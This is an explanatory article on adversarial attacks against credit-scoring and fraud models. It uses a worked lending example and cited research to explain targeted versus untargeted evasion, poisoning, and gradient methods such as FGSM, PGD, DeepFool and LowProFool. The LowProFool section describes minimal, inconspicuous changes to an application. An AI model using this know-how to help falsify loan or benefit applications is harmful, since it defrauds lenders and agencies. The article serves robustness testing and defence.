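# Targeted and untargeted adversarial attacks on credit-scoring and other decision models

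## How do credit-scoring models decide, and how can they be attacked?

A credit-scoring model uses facts about an applicant to estimate how likely that person is to default, or fail to repay a loan as agreed. The lender compares the estimate with a threshold and approves or rejects the application. Fraud departments use the same kind of model to pass or block payments, and a public agency can use one to decide whether a claimant is eligible for a benefit. In each case, the model's input is one row of a table, and the institution uses the output to make a yes-or-no decision.

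An adversarial attack on a credit-scoring model is a deliberate change to the data it uses, intended to cause a wrong decision. Most research on these attacks concerns images, where an attacker can alter pixels too slightly for anyone to see. Research on tabular data is newer and more scattered. In *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning*, Dyrmishi, Djilani and colleagues (2025) reviewed 53 studies found through a systematic search, in areas including credit scoring and fraud detection. They illustrate the danger with a hypothetical fraud detector that blocks a fraudulent payment of 100 euros but allows the same payment at 101 euros.

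### From application to decision

Suppose an applicant, Ben, asks for a loan. The lender first turns his application into a record, a row with one entry for each fact. Real records can have many entries. *Adversarial Training for Tabular Credit Scoring* (Niewzwaag, Veth and colleagues, 2026) uses almost 400,000 loans from the US peer-to-peer lender Lending Club, each with 28 features covering the borrower, the loan and the borrower's credit history. Ben's record has three entries: his income (*a*), his card utilisation (*u*), which is the share of his credit-card limit he is using, and the length of his credit history (*h*). The lender scales each so that 0 is the lowest value it deals with and 1 is the highest. Ben's record is (0.5, 0.3, 0.3).

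The model then combines the entries into one number:

*z* = 0.5 − 2*a* + 3*u* − 2*h*

Higher income and a longer history lower *z*, and heavier card use raises it. For Ben, *z* = 0.5 − 1.0 + 0.9 − 0.6 = −0.2. *z* is the log-odds of default, which is the natural logarithm of the ratio of the probability of default to the probability of repayment. The lender converts *z* to a probability of default by computing 1 / (1 + e^(−*z*)), which gives 0.45 for Ben.

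Last comes the cut-off. This lender rejects when *z* is 0 or more, or in other words when default is at least as likely as repayment. Ben is just below the line and gets his loan. Three other people apply to the same lender:

| Applicant | Income *a* | Utilisation *u* | History *h* | Log-odds *z* | Probability of default | Decision | If given the loan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.5 | −0.8 | 31% | Approve | Would repay |
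| Ben | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.3 | −0.2 | 45% | Approve | Would repay |
| Cal | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 60% | Reject | Would default |
| Dee | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 2.1 | 89% | Reject | Would default |

All four decisions are correct, but their margins differ. Ben and Cal are close to the cut-off, on opposite sides, and Dee is far above it.

The weights in the formula come from data on past loans, but each bank sets the cut-off to suit its own appetite for risk, according to the US bank regulator FDIC's *Risk Management Examination Manual for Credit Card Activities* (2007). The European Central Bank's *AI workshops with banks 2025* (2025), which covers workshops with 13 banks, reports that their credit models support a human decision-maker, except on some small retail loans, where the decision is automated. Their fraud models work in real time and raise alerts for investigators to follow up. An attacker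 who fools the model may therefore still have to get past a person, most often when the sum is large.

### The models

The formula for Ben is a logistic regression, the simplest of the model families in common use. It multiplies each fact by a fixed weight and adds up the results, so anyone who has the weights can see what each fact contributed. Traditional scorecards also add up a contribution from each fact. The German credit agency SCHUFA now publishes one, which adds the points for twelve criteria to give a score from 100 to 999, where a higher score means a safer borrower. For missed payments, SCHUFA gives 264 points to a person with none on file and 100 to someone who has just settled one, rising to 135 a year after settlement and 152 after two years.

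A decision tree applies a series of tests to a record, such as whether utilisation is above 0.6 or the credit history is shorter than two years, and assigns an estimate to the end of each path. A single tree is crude, so lenders combine many into an ensemble. In gradient boosting, the most successful version, each new tree corrects the errors of the earlier ones. An ensemble's output changes in steps, so a small change in income may have no effect, or may move the record across a threshold and shift the score abruptly.

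Neural networks pass the record through layers of weighted sums, each followed by a non-linear function, so they can represent interactions that a single weighted sum misses. Their output usually varies smoothly with the numerical inputs, which makes it possible to calculate how a slight change in each input would move the score. This is also true of logistic regression but not of tree ensembles, which matters a good deal when designing an attack.

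*AI's impact on banking* (Singh, Schupbach and colleagues, 2025) found that the 13 banks in the European workshops used mainly tree-based models for both credit scoring and fraud detection, and neural networks mainly for fraud detection. It warns against generalising from so small a sample. According to PYMNTS's *Affirm Rebuilds Underwriting to Approve Borrowers a Credit Score Can’t See* (2026), the instalment lender Affirm now makes loan decisions at US checkouts using a transformer, the type of neural network behind large language models. The model takes account of the order and timing of events in a shopper's credit history.

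The model families differ less in predictive power than their designs might suggest. *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (Baesens, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) compared 33 methods on 14 sets of default data. Logistic regression remains a reference model for regulators and the industry, while gradient boosting was long the strongest performer. Tabular foundation models, which are networks pretrained on large collections of mostly artificial tables, now slightly outperform gradient boosting, with an average score of 0.764 against 0.750 on a measure of ranking explained below. A lender therefore gives up little accuracy by choosing one family over another, and could reasonably consider other properties, such as resistance to attack.

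### Two errors with different prices

A model that chooses between two answers can make two kinds of error. In credit scoring, it can approve someone who will default (a false approval) or reject someone who would have repaid (a false rejection). In fraud detection, the equivalent errors are letting a fraudulent payment through and blocking a legitimate one. In a benefits office, they are paying someone who does not qualify and refusing someone who does, and the claimant bears most of the harm from a wrongful refusal.

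A false approval usually costs a lender more than a false rejection, because it puts the money lent at risk, while a false rejection loses only the profit on the loan. If a borrower defaults on $10,000 and the lender recovers only 40%, the lender loses $6,000, whereas the profit on a good loan of that size might be $1,200. These figures are invented, but their five-to-one ratio matches a convention in the research. The German credit dataset, a standard test set distributed by the UCI Machine Learning Repository, includes a cost table that assigns 5 to classifying a bad customer as good and 1 to the reverse. The loans date from 1973 to 1975, so the dataset does not measure modern lending. The version most researchers have used also contains severe coding errors, according to UCI's corrected edition, *South German Credit* (2019).

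Costs like these determine where the cut-off should be. With a probability of default *p*, approval has an expected cost of 5*p* and rejection an expected cost of 1 − *p*. Rejection is cheaper once *p* exceeds one sixth, which corresponds to a *z* of about −1.6. A lender who applied the five-to-one ratio would reject all four applicants in the table, including Ana. The example uses a cut-off of 0, which treats the two errors as equally bad, because it makes the arithmetic easy to follow.

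False approvals are also easier to detect than false rejections. A lender discovers a false approval when the borrower stops paying, but it cannot observe whether a rejected applicant would have repaid. Credit researchers study how to handle these missing outcomes under the name "reject inference". An attack that caused good applicants to be refused could go unnoticed for longer than one that let bad applicants in.

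### Measuring a model, with and without an attacker

Accuracy, the share of all decisions that are correct, is the most familiar measure but a rather poor one in lending, because most borrowers repay. In the Lending Club data about one loan in five went bad, so a lender that approved everyone would be right about 80% of the time. The logistic regression that Niewzwaag and colleagues trained reached 82.6%, which is only slightly higher.

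Default recall, the share of true defaulters whom the model flags, is a fairer measure. It is zero for the lender that approves everybody and was 75.6% for the logistic regression. The neural network and the transformer in the same study were within a percentage point of that. But only 54% of the loans that the logistic regression flagged actually defaulted. On a test set of roughly 62,600 loans, these rates amount to about 3,000 false approvals and 7,900 false rejections, even without an attack.

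Both measures depend on the cut-off, but the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (ROC AUC) does not. It is the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen defaulter a higher risk score than a randomly chosen repayer. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is a perfect ranking. Ana, Ben, Cal and Dee are ranked perfectly, so the AUC for them is 1. Baesens and colleagues chose AUC as their main measure for default prediction because it does not depend on a cut-off. For the same reason, a lender cannot tell from an AUC how many mistakes it will make at its chosen cut-off.

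The three Lending Club models have AUCs between 0.903 and 0.906. That is very high for credit scoring, where the best average in the 14-dataset comparison was 0.764. The gap suggests that something in the Lending Club table makes default unusually easy to predict. Results on how such models hold up under attack may not carry over to portfolios where predictions are less certain.

Two further measures apply when a model is under attack. The attack success rate is the share of attempted records on which the attack gets the result it sought. Robust accuracy, which Niewzwaag and colleagues call adversarial accuracy, is the share of records that the model still classifies correctly under attack. Dyrmishi and colleagues point out that the two add up to 100% only if the attack starts exclusively from records that the model classified correctly. Suppose a model classifies 80 of 100 records correctly,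 and an attack causes it to misclassify 20 of those 80. The attack's success rate on the correctly classified records is 25%, but robust accuracy over the whole set is 60%, because the model had already misclassified 20 records before the attack. The two measures may also not add up to 100% when the attacker wants only one kind of error, such as mistaken approvals. Both are hard to interpret without knowing the method of attack and its budget, which is the largest change to a record that the experimenter allowed.

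### When the attacker acts, and what the attacker knows

*Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), separates attacks at the training stage from attacks on a model already in use. In a test-time attack, also called evasion, the attacker alters the record that a finished model reads. An applicant who overstates her income to get under the cut-off is carrying out this kind of attack, even if she uses no mathematics. In a poisoning attack, which happens earlier, the attacker inserts or alters some of the data the lender uses to train the model, so that the model's weights come out wrong. Everyone who applies afterwards is scored by the damaged model, including people who reported every fact truthfully.

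Unlike a test-time attack, a poisoning attack takes effect only when the lender trains or retrains its model. Singh and colleagues report that none of the 13 banks in the European workshops lets a model keep learning on its own after deployment. At such a bank, a corrupted record cannot affect the model until the next rebuild, which gives staff a chance to find it.

Attacks also differ in how much the attacker knows about the model. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the formula and its weights and can calculate which change would alter a decision without submitting any records. Vassilev and colleagues regard such full knowledge as a very strong assumption, and white-box attacks are mainly used to test a system against the worst case. An attacker with only query access cannot see inside the model but can submit records and observe the results. If the reply includes the score, each query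 shows whether a change helped and by how much. If the reply is only a yes or a no, most small changes appear to have no effect, so the search takes longer. Limits on the number of queries and checks for suspicious patterns among them make the attack harder still. It is especially difficult for a loan applicant, who may get only one answer per application.

An attacker with no access to the lender's model can train a substitute on similar data, alter a record until the substitute misclassifies it, and hope that the real model does too. This often works because models trained on similar data tend to have similar boundaries between approval and rejection. Other attackers have partial knowledge. They might know which facts a lender uses but not their weights, or have data like the lender's without having seen the model.

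For some deployed credit scores, the assumption that an attacker has full knowledge of the model is close to true. BBVA's *The new SCHUFA score* reports that the new score replaced a calculation from about 250 data points. Consumers have been able to see the new score's twelve criteria since March 2026, and SCHUFA intends people to be able to work out their own scores from the formula. According to SCHUFA's *Are all corporate customers already receiving the new score*, about a quarter of the companies that used its older industry scores have adopted the new one, and the transition period runs to the end of 2028. Someone who knows the formula can work out the score but not the whole decision, because banks combine the score with other data and set their own cut-offs.

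## What does "targeted" mean when the answer is only yes or no?

Researchers use "targeted attack" for two different things: trying to make the model give a chosen outcome, such as approval, and trying to change its decision on a chosen record, such as one applicant's. A lender told that its model withstood targeted attacks needs to know which kind the testers tried, because a model can resist one and fail against the other.

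More specific names avoid the problem. An attack is approval-directed if the attacker tries to turn rejections into approvals, and rejection-directed if the attacker tries to turn approvals into rejections. A chosen-record attack succeeds only if it changes the decision on records selected in advance. An untargeted attack succeeds if it causes any error, in either direction. A chosen-record attack can also have a direction. If Dee alters her own application to get a loan, her attack is both chosen-record and approval-directed.

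### Where the two meanings came from

The meaning based on records is the older one. Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2006), in *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?*, classified attacks on systems that learn to tell hostile network traffic from normal traffic along three axes. "Influence" separates attacks on the training data from attacks on a finished model. "Specificity" runs from targeted attacks, which concern one data point or a small set, to indiscriminate ones, where the attacker's goal can be as general as "any false negative". "Security violation" concerns the kind of error. An integrity attack gets hostile traffic accepted as normal, while an availability attack causes so many false negatives and false positives that the system becomes unusable.

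A credit model flags likely defaulters just as an intrusion detector flags hostile traffic, so a false negative is a false approval and a false positive is a false rejection. An integrity attack on a lender is directed at approval. An availability attack, as defined in 2006, is closest to an untargeted attack that succeeds on a large scale.

The definition of availability soon shifted. In *The security of machine learning* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2010), an availability attack usually works through false positives, which block harmless inputs. In lending, that would make it rejection-directed. The paper also treats the three axes as independent, which gives at least eight kinds of attack. The taxonomy therefore included the direction of the error from the start, but didn't use the word "targeted" to describe it.

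Spam filtering shows why the axes need to be separate. A spammer who has to get a particular message past the filter wants the same kind of error as one who sends many variants and needs any one of them to arrive, but Barreno and colleagues class only the first spammer's attack as targeted. Attacks that make a filter block legitimate email can be just as selective. In *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, Nelson, Barreno and colleagues made a filter useless in general by controlling 1% of its training messages, and also devised "focused" attacks that stopped a victim from receiving specific legitimate emails.

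The outcome-based meaning of "targeted" became common with research on image classifiers, which may choose among a thousand classes, so an attacker has to decide whether any wrong label will do. In *Adversarial Examples*, Yuan, He and colleagues (2017) use face recognition to illustrate this. They call an attack targeted if the attacker wants to pass as an authorised user, since the system must output that user's name, and non-targeted if the attacker only wants to avoid recognition, since any other name is acceptable. In *Security Matters*, Li, Li and colleagues (2018) traced the confusion to whether the attack is aimed at a particular input or a particular output. They point out that older work on network security mostly dealt with two classes, so there was little need to specify the output.

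Muñoz-González, Paudice and colleagues (2017) offered a remedy in *Towards Poisoning of Deep Learning Algorithms with Back-gradient Optimization* by adding an axis called "error specificity" for problems with more than two classes. Biggio and Roli (2017) adopted it in *Wild Patterns*, a history of the field, alongside the older axis, "attack specificity". Attack specificity describes which records the attacker wants misclassified, and is either targeted or indiscriminate. Error specificity describes which wrong answer the attacker wants, and is either specific or generic. They explain in a footnote that an earlier paper had used "targeted" and "indiscriminate" for specific and generic errors, and that they did not follow it because readers could confuse the two axes.

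The remedy did not settle the meaning of "targeted". The 2025 taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) uses the word in two senses. In it, Vassilev and colleagues classify attacks that cause wrong decisions mainly by the attacker's objective. An availability breakdown disrupts other people's access to a working system, while an integrity violation makes the model produce the outputs the attacker wants. Poisoning that degrades the model on all records is an availability attack. Targeted poisoning, which changes the model's output on a few selected records, is an integrity attack, as is test-time evasion. In the discussion of evasion, however, a "targeted" attack is one where the attacker selects the class.

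| | Which records? | Which error? |
|---|---|---|
| Barreno and colleagues, 2006 | Targeted or indiscriminate | Integrity (false negatives) or availability (many errors of both kinds) |
| Barreno and colleagues, 2010 | Targeted or indiscriminate | Integrity (false negatives) or availability (usually false positives) |
| Biggio and Roli | Targeted or indiscriminate | Specific or generic |
| Yuan and colleagues | No separate category | Targeted or non-targeted; separately, false positive or false negative |
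| Vassilev and colleagues, on poisoning | Targeted poisoning or availability poisoning | No separate category |
| Vassilev and colleagues, on evasion | No separate category | Targeted or untargeted |

"Targeted" may have two uses because the two kinds of attack leave the attacker with different choices. A test-time attack always starts from a particular record, and altering Cal's application doesn't affect Ana's, so the remaining choice is which answer to aim for. Poisoning changes the model that scores everyone, so the attacker has to decide which applicants' decisions should change and whether the rest should stay the same.

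The schemes also define "integrity" and "availability" differently, so neither term reliably indicates the direction of a lending error. Suppose somebody alters Ben's record so that the lender refuses him. Under the 2010 definitions this is an availability attack, because it shuts out a good applicant. Under NIST's it is an integrity violation, because it is a test-time attack that produces the output the attacker wanted.

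### One record, two possible answers

Let *x* be a record, *y* the correct decision on it and *f*(*x*) the model's decision. The attacker replaces *x* with an altered record *x*′. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, a guide to testing defences, give two conditions for success:

- Untargeted: *f*(*x*′) ≠ *y*
- Targeted at class *t*: *f*(*x*′) = *t*

In both cases the change from *x* to *x*′ must stay within the budget ε. Here "targeted" refers to the outcome, and neither condition specifies which records the attacker cares about.

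With only two classes, targeted and untargeted attacks can have the same condition for success. Cal would default, and the model correctly rejects him. The only possible error on his record is an approval, so an attacker who wants any error and one who wants an approval will accept the same altered records. Rosenberg, Shabtai and colleagues (2021) explain this in terms of probability in *Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks and Defense Methods in the Cyber Security*. The two class probabilities add up to 1, so lowering the probability of the current class raises that of the other. Yuan and colleagues also call the two attacks equivalent for binary classification.

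This equivalence helps an attacker who works through a substitute model. When there are many classes, an altered input that fools both the substitute and the real model rarely pushes the real model into the class the attacker wanted. Rosenberg and colleagues note that this problem goes away with two classes. If Cal's altered application changes the real lender's decision at all, he gets his loan.

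The equivalence depends on the model's original answer being correct. Suppose a fifth applicant, Eli, would repay but the model rejects him. The untargeted condition is already met before anyone alters his record. An approval-directed attack must still change the model's answer, and if it succeeds, the lender makes the correct decision. Carlini and colleagues note that many papers require the original input to be correctly classified, while some count any change from the model's original answer as a success. Under that looser rule, the untargeted and approval-directed attacks on Eli are again equivalent, but "success" no longer means that the lender has made an error.

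### Four attacks on four applicants

The equivalence no longer holds when the attack covers more than one person. The lender from the previous section rejects an applicant when *z* = 0.5 − 2*a* + 3*u* − 2*h* is 0 or more. An attacker can change income (*a*) and card utilisation (*u*) by up to 0.1 each, in either direction, but cannot change the length of credit history (*h*). The income change moves *z* by up to 0.2 and the utilisation change moves it by up to 0.3, so the attacker can move anyone's *z* by at most 0.5.

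| Applicant | *z* before | Lowest possible *z* | Highest possible *z* | Can the decision change? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | −0.8 | −1.3 | −0.3 | No |
| Ben | −0.2 | −0.7 | 0.3 | Yes, to rejection |
| Cal | 0.4 | −0.1 | 0.9 | Yes, to approval |
| Dee | 2.1 | 1.6 | 2.6 | No |

The model's weights and the attacker's budget are now fixed. Only the goal differs between the following attacks:

| Attack | Decisions changed | Approved afterwards | Accuracy | Successes |
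|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | Ana, Ben | 100% | Not applicable |
| Untargeted | Ben, Cal | Ana, Cal | 50% | 2 of 4 |
| Approval-directed | Cal | Ana, Ben, Cal | 75% | 1 of 2 |
| Rejection-directed | Ben | Ana | 75% | 1 of 2 |
| Chosen-record, on Dee | None | Ana, Ben | 100% | 0 of 1 |

The untargeted attack reduces accuracy twice as much as either directed attack because it pushes each applicant towards the decision that is wrong for that person. It raises Ben's *z* and lowers Cal's. The approval-directed attack lowers the *z* of rejected applicants but doesn't change Ben's, because the lender has already approved him.

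The attack success rate, however, is 50% for the untargeted attack and for both directed ones, because a directed attack attempts only the two records whose original decision is the opposite of its target. The two directed attacks produce the same accuracy from opposite errors, a bad loan to Cal and the loss of a good customer, which cost the lender very different amounts. The untargeted attack leaves two people approved, as before, so a lender that monitored only its approval rate would see no change, although half of its decisions were now wrong.

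Dee's result is different because she is so far from the cut-off. To get a loan, she has to bring *z* down by more than 2.1. If she moves both facts by the same amount, each has to move by more than 0.42, which would take her income from 0.2 to above 0.62 and her utilisation from 0.8 to below 0.38. Lowering utilisation alone would also work if it fell below 0.1. Raising income alone would not work, because even at the top of the scale her *z* would be 0.5 and the lender would still reject her. The model's 50% accuracy under untargeted attack describes the whole group, in which the people whose decisions change are the ones near the cut-off, so it doesn't show any of this about Dee.

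The gap between the goals can be much wider in a realistic portfolio, where most borrowers repay. In the Lending Club test from the previous section, an untargeted attack that succeeded on every record would reduce the logistic regression's accuracy to zero. An approval-directed attack that succeeded on every rejected record would make the lender approve everybody, including every defaulter. Accuracy would fall only from 82.6% to about 80%, because the lender would also approve thousands of people like Eli, whom the model had wrongly rejected. Someone who measured only accuracy would conclude that the attack had done almost nothing.

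Both surveys that call the attacks equivalent do consider direction to some extent. Yuan and colleagues list false-positive and false-negative attacks under a separate heading, and Rosenberg and colleagues separate integrity from availability. The equivalence holds for a single record that the model classifies correctly, but it doesn't mean that one untargeted test is enough for a yes-or-no model. Carlini and colleagues give the example of malware detection, where the defender may care only about malicious programs that pass as harmless, because that error is dangerous and the opposite one may be of no interest.

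The attacker's goal can also be written as a quantity to maximise or minimise. *Security Evaluation of Pattern Classifiers under Attack* (Biggio, Fumera and Roli, 2017; first published in a journal in 2014) gives the example of an indiscriminate integrity attack, which maximises the share of malicious samples the model misclassifies. For a lender, this is the share of defaulters it approves, or 100% minus default recall. An untargeted attacker would minimise accuracy. An attacker with a chosen record would consider only the decision on that record.

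For poisoning, Muñoz-González and colleagues define the two goals using the model's loss, a number that grows as its predictions get further from a set of labels. An attacker who wants generic errors maximises the loss against the true labels. An attacker who wants specific errors replaces the true labels with the desired ones and minimises the loss against those. The researchers consider specific errors plausible only when there are more than two classes, which seems too narrow for lending. An attacker could relabel every defaulter as a good borrower and leave the good borrowers' labels alone. The same formula would then describe an attack that seeks approvals from a two-class model. Their formulation allows this, since they note that some of the attacker's labels may match the true ones, either to avoid disturbing normal operation or to affect only certain users.

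### Loan grades

Many lenders do more than approve or reject. Suppose this lender assigns a grade that determines the interest rate: A if *z* is below −1, B from −1 up to 0, C from 0 up to 1, and D from 1 upwards. Ben, at −0.2, gets a B, which we assume is the correct grade.

There are now three wrong answers for Ben, and the two conditions differ even for his record alone. With the same budget of 0.1 per feature, his *z* can range from −0.7 to 0.3. An untargeted attack succeeds by pushing him into grade C, where he pays more. An attack aimed at grade A fails because it needs *z* to fall below −1. Reaching grade C takes a change of only 0.04 in each feature, while reaching grade A takes more than 0.16. An applicant who used an untargeted method from the research literature could therefore get a worse loan from an attack that counts as a success.

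Yuan and colleagues explain that untargeted attacks are generally easier because more results are acceptable. One way to build such an attack is to run a targeted attack for each wrong class and keep the one that needs the smallest change. For Ben, this method would choose C every time. A tester who wants to know whether applicants can get cheaper credit has to count upgrades separately from downgrades.

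### Who would want each result?

The most obvious attacker is an applicant who wants a loan. The attack is approval-directed and concerns only the applicant's own record. A small misstatement is enough for someone in Cal's position, whereas Dee would have to invent a different financial profile.

An applicant's interests are not always opposed to the lender's. Barreno and colleagues assume that the attacker gains whatever the defender loses, though they say this is only to simplify their explanation and their arguments do not depend on it. The assumption suits spam better than credit. If Eli overstates his income, gets the loan and repays it, both he and the lender gain from that loan. It is still an attack, because he deliberately altered the record to change the decision, but counting every successful attack of this kind as a loss to the lender would overstate the harm.

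Public benefits create a similar motive. Vassilev and colleagues report that ID.me, a face recognition service that US state agencies used to check claimants' identities, found more than 80,000 attempts to fool it in the second half of 2020. People used masks, deepfakes and pictures of others to claim unemployment benefits fraudulently. Because the system analyzed faces rather than tabular data, the figure doesn't indicate how often people manipulate eligibility models. But it does show that many people will try to deceive an automated check when acceptance leads to money.

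A fraud ring also wants approvals but has less reason to care which ones. With a hundred stolen identities or card numbers, it can try them all and use whatever gets through. In their 2006 table, Barreno and colleagues distinguish the targeted attacker, who needs to permit a specific intrusion, from the indiscriminate attacker, who needs to permit at least one. If each attempt had an independent 2% chance of success, a ring making a hundred attempts would have an 87% chance of getting at least one approval. Real attempts are unlikely to be independent, because a lender that catches one can look for others like it, but the ring still has a large advantage over a person with a single application.

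A competitor might prefer rejections. Barreno and colleagues imagine an unscrupulous merchant who wants a security system to block traffic to a rival's online shop. The equivalent in lending would be a firm that made a rival's model refuse good borrowers, who would then look for credit elsewhere. Such a firm could also profit from the rival's bad loans, so it is one of the few attackers that could benefit from errors in both directions. The merchant is hypothetical and is not evidence that any lender has attempted this.

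Someone hostile to a particular applicant, such as a former partner or a business rival, would want that person's application rejected. The closest precedent is the focused attack by Nelson and colleagues, in which the victim fails to receive certain emails while the filter may appear to work normally. In lending, this attacker has a harder task than an applicant filling in their own form, because the attacker has to get false information into someone else's file, for example by impersonating them. The victim might see only an ordinary refusal and have no reason to suspect interference.

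Untargeted attacks are of little use to any of these people except perhaps the competitor, and their main users are testers. Carlini and colleagues list worst-case testing as a reason to study attacks even where no real adversary is likely. For a yes-or-no model, an untargeted search covers both false approvals and false rejections in one run, and testers can separate the two by recording the direction of each changed decision. They would still need a separate run for applicants like Eli, since an untargeted search need not alter a record that the model already gets wrong.

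## How is a record altered to change the decision on it?

To turn Cal's rejection into an approval, an attacker must work out which facts to change, in which direction and by how much. The example lender's formula makes this easy, because its weights show that a higher income and lower card use both reduce *z*. Nobody can read a neural network or a large ensemble of trees this way, so the attacker needs a search method. Which method works depends on the type of model and how much of it the attacker can see. Turning an untargeted search into a directed one usually takes a small edit, such as a different label or a reversed inequality.

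### Following the gradient

The gradient of a model's output is a list of slopes, one for each fact in the record. Each slope is how fast the output changes as that fact increases. For the example lender, the gradient of *z* is (−2, 3, −2) for every applicant. A neural network's slopes differ from record to record, but anyone with the network's weights can calculate them.

Most attacks use the gradient of the loss, *J*(*x*, *y*), which measures how badly the model's output for record *x* fits the label *y*. The usual loss is cross-entropy, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gives to that label. The model gives Cal a 60% chance of default, so his loss is about 0.5 on "default", his true label, and about 0.9 on "repay".

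The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes a single step:

- Untargeted: *x*′ = *x* + ε · sign(∇*J*(*x*, *y*))
- Directed at label *t*: *x*′ = *x* − ε · sign(∇*J*(*x*, *t*))

∇*J* stands for the slopes of the loss, and "sign" keeps only whether each slope is positive or negative, so every value in the record with a non-zero slope changes by the full budget ε. The untargeted rule adds this change to raise the loss on the true label. The targeted rule differs only in using the label the attacker wants and subtracting the change, which lowers the loss on that label.

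Both rules change Cal's record in the same way, because raising the loss on "default" and lowering the loss on "repay" each mean raising income and reducing utilisation. With a budget of 0.1 and a fixed credit history, his record goes from (0.4, 0.5, 0.4) to (0.5, 0.4, 0.4), *z* falls to −0.1, and he gets the loan.

The model wrongly rejects Eli. Because his true label is "repay", the untargeted rule raises the loss on that label and moves his record further into rejection, whereas the approval-directed rule moves it towards approval.

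Projected gradient descent (PGD) replaces the single step with many smaller ones of size α:

*x*ₖ₊₁ = Proj(*x*ₖ + α · sign(∇*J*(*x*ₖ, *y*)))

After each step, the projection "Proj" pulls any value that has moved more than ε from its original back within that limit. The search usually starts from a random point within the limit, while the closely related basic iterative method (BIM) starts from the original record. Both can be made targeted with the same two changes as FGSM. Repeating the step doesn't improve an attack on logistic regression, because the model's slopes always point the same way, but a neural network's slopes can change direction along the path, so recalculating them helps.

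In *Adversarial Robustness in Financial Machine Learning*, Baviskar (2025) applied FGSM and PGD to credit-scoring and fraud data with a budget of 0.05. In the example, that budget could change *z* by up to 0.25, enough to get Ben's loan denied but not to get Cal's approved.

The quality of the search matters as well as the budget, because a poorly executed attack can make a model look robust when it isn't. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, identified PGD's fixed step size as a weakness. Their version starts with steps of 2ε, halves them when progress stalls and returns to the best point found so far. They combined it with two other attacks as AutoAttack and re-tested 49 image classifiers that other researchers had presented as robust. Robust accuracy was lower than originally reported for 48 of them,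 and by more than 10 percentage points for 13.

### The shortest way across the cut-off

FGSM and PGD use a fixed budget. DeepFool instead looks for the smallest change that alters the decision. It treats the model as a straight-line formula in the neighbourhood of the record, calculates the shortest path to the boundary between the two answers, moves there and repeats the calculation until the answer changes. For a logistic regression, one step is exact:

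*r* = −*z* · *w* / ‖*w*‖²

Here *r* is the change to the record, *w* is the vector of weights on the facts the attacker can change, and ‖*w*‖² is the sum of their squares. For Cal, *w* is (−2, 3) and ‖*w*‖² is 13, so his income rises by 0.062 and his utilisation falls by 0.092. This puts him exactly on the cut-off, where the lender still rejects him, so the attacker adds an overshoot, typically 2%.

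"Smallest" depends on how the attacker measures a change. Each row below gives the change that takes Cal to the cut-off at the lowest cost under a different measure:

| Quantity to minimise | Change in income | Change in utilisation |
|---|---|---|
| Total of all changes | 0 | −0.133 |
| Straight-line distance (DeepFool) | +0.062 | −0.092 |
| Largest single change (FGSM's budget) | +0.080 | −0.080 |

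An applicant who wanted to misstate as few facts as possible could also change utilisation alone, or raise income alone by 0.2.

DeepFool tries to change the model's current decision, whether or not that decision is correct. When there are only two possible decisions, the attacker controls the direction of the change by choosing which records to alter. Running DeepFool on rejected applicants, such as Eli, searches for approvals, and running it on approved applicants searches for rejections. When there are several loan grades, it moves the record toward the closest boundary. The method is easy to adapt to target a chosen class, although Lindqvist (2021) states in *Target Training Does Adversarial Training Without Adversarial Samples* that DeepFool has no targeted equivalent. Croce and Hein made a targeted version of a similar attack, FAB, by measuring the distance only to the boundary with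 the wanted class.

A loan officer may also look at the altered application, and some facts attract more scrutiny than others. Ballet, Renard and colleagues (2019), in *Imperceptible Adversarial Attacks on Tabular Data*, designed LowProFool, short for "low profile", for an applicant in this position. They illustrate the idea with someone who gets across the boundary by changing the number of pets on the form instead of the salary. The method minimises

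*J*(*x* + *r*, *t*) + λ‖*v* ⊙ *r*‖

The first term is the loss on the wanted label *t*, which is always the opposite of the model's current decision. In the second term, ⊙ multiplies each change by the importance *v* of that fact, so changes to important facts add more to the total, and λ sets the term's weight. The search uses gradient descent on the whole expression and keeps each fact within the range found in the data. It returns the version with the lowest weighted change among those that changed the decision.

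Suppose loan officers care twice as much about income as about utilisation. The least noticeable way to bring Cal to the cut-off is then to raise his income by only 0.02 and lower his utilisation by 0.12. This changes his record more overall than DeepFool does, but less of the change is to his income.

Ballet and colleagues had no loan officers to consult, so they used the strength of each fact's correlation with the outcome as its importance. They attacked neural networks trained on four sets of credit data, with 250 test records from each:

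| Share of decisions changed | LowProFool | DeepFool | FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|
| German credit | 94.0% | 100% | 19.2% |
| Credit card default | 85.6% | 99.6% | 58.8% |
| Australian credit | 96.8% | 100% | 0% |
| Lending Club | 94.4% | 99.6% | 0% |

LowProFool's changes were on average 1.7 times as large as DeepFool's in unweighted distance, but smaller on all four datasets when weighted by importance. On the Australian data they were still conspicuous, because the weighted change was about four times the distance from a typical record to its nearest neighbour. Ballet and colleagues also dropped facts with unordered categories and treated whole numbers as continuous, so some of the altered records might not be valid on a real form. Each search aimed for a particular label, but the success rates combine new approvals with new rejections, so they don't show how often a rejected applicant got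 a loan.

### Five gradient attacks compared

*TabAttackBench* (He, Ouyang and colleagues, 2025) is the broadest comparison of these methods on tabular data. It covers FGSM, BIM, PGD, DeepFool and the Carlini and Wagner attack, which minimises the size of the change plus a penalty for correct classification. The attacks, along with random noise as a baseline, were run on a logistic regression, a standard neural network and two transformers, each trained on 11 datasets. All the attacks were untargeted, and the benchmark includes no tree ensembles or lending data. The datasets most similar to credit records are census data used to predict income and COMPAS, a criminal justice dataset.

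FGSM, BIM and PGD changed the most decisions, and FGSM often did as well as the other two, which are slower. Logistic regression was the easiest model to attack on datasets with only numerical features. On datasets that also had categorical features, attacks generally had to be allowed larger changes to succeed as often against the transformers as against the simpler models.

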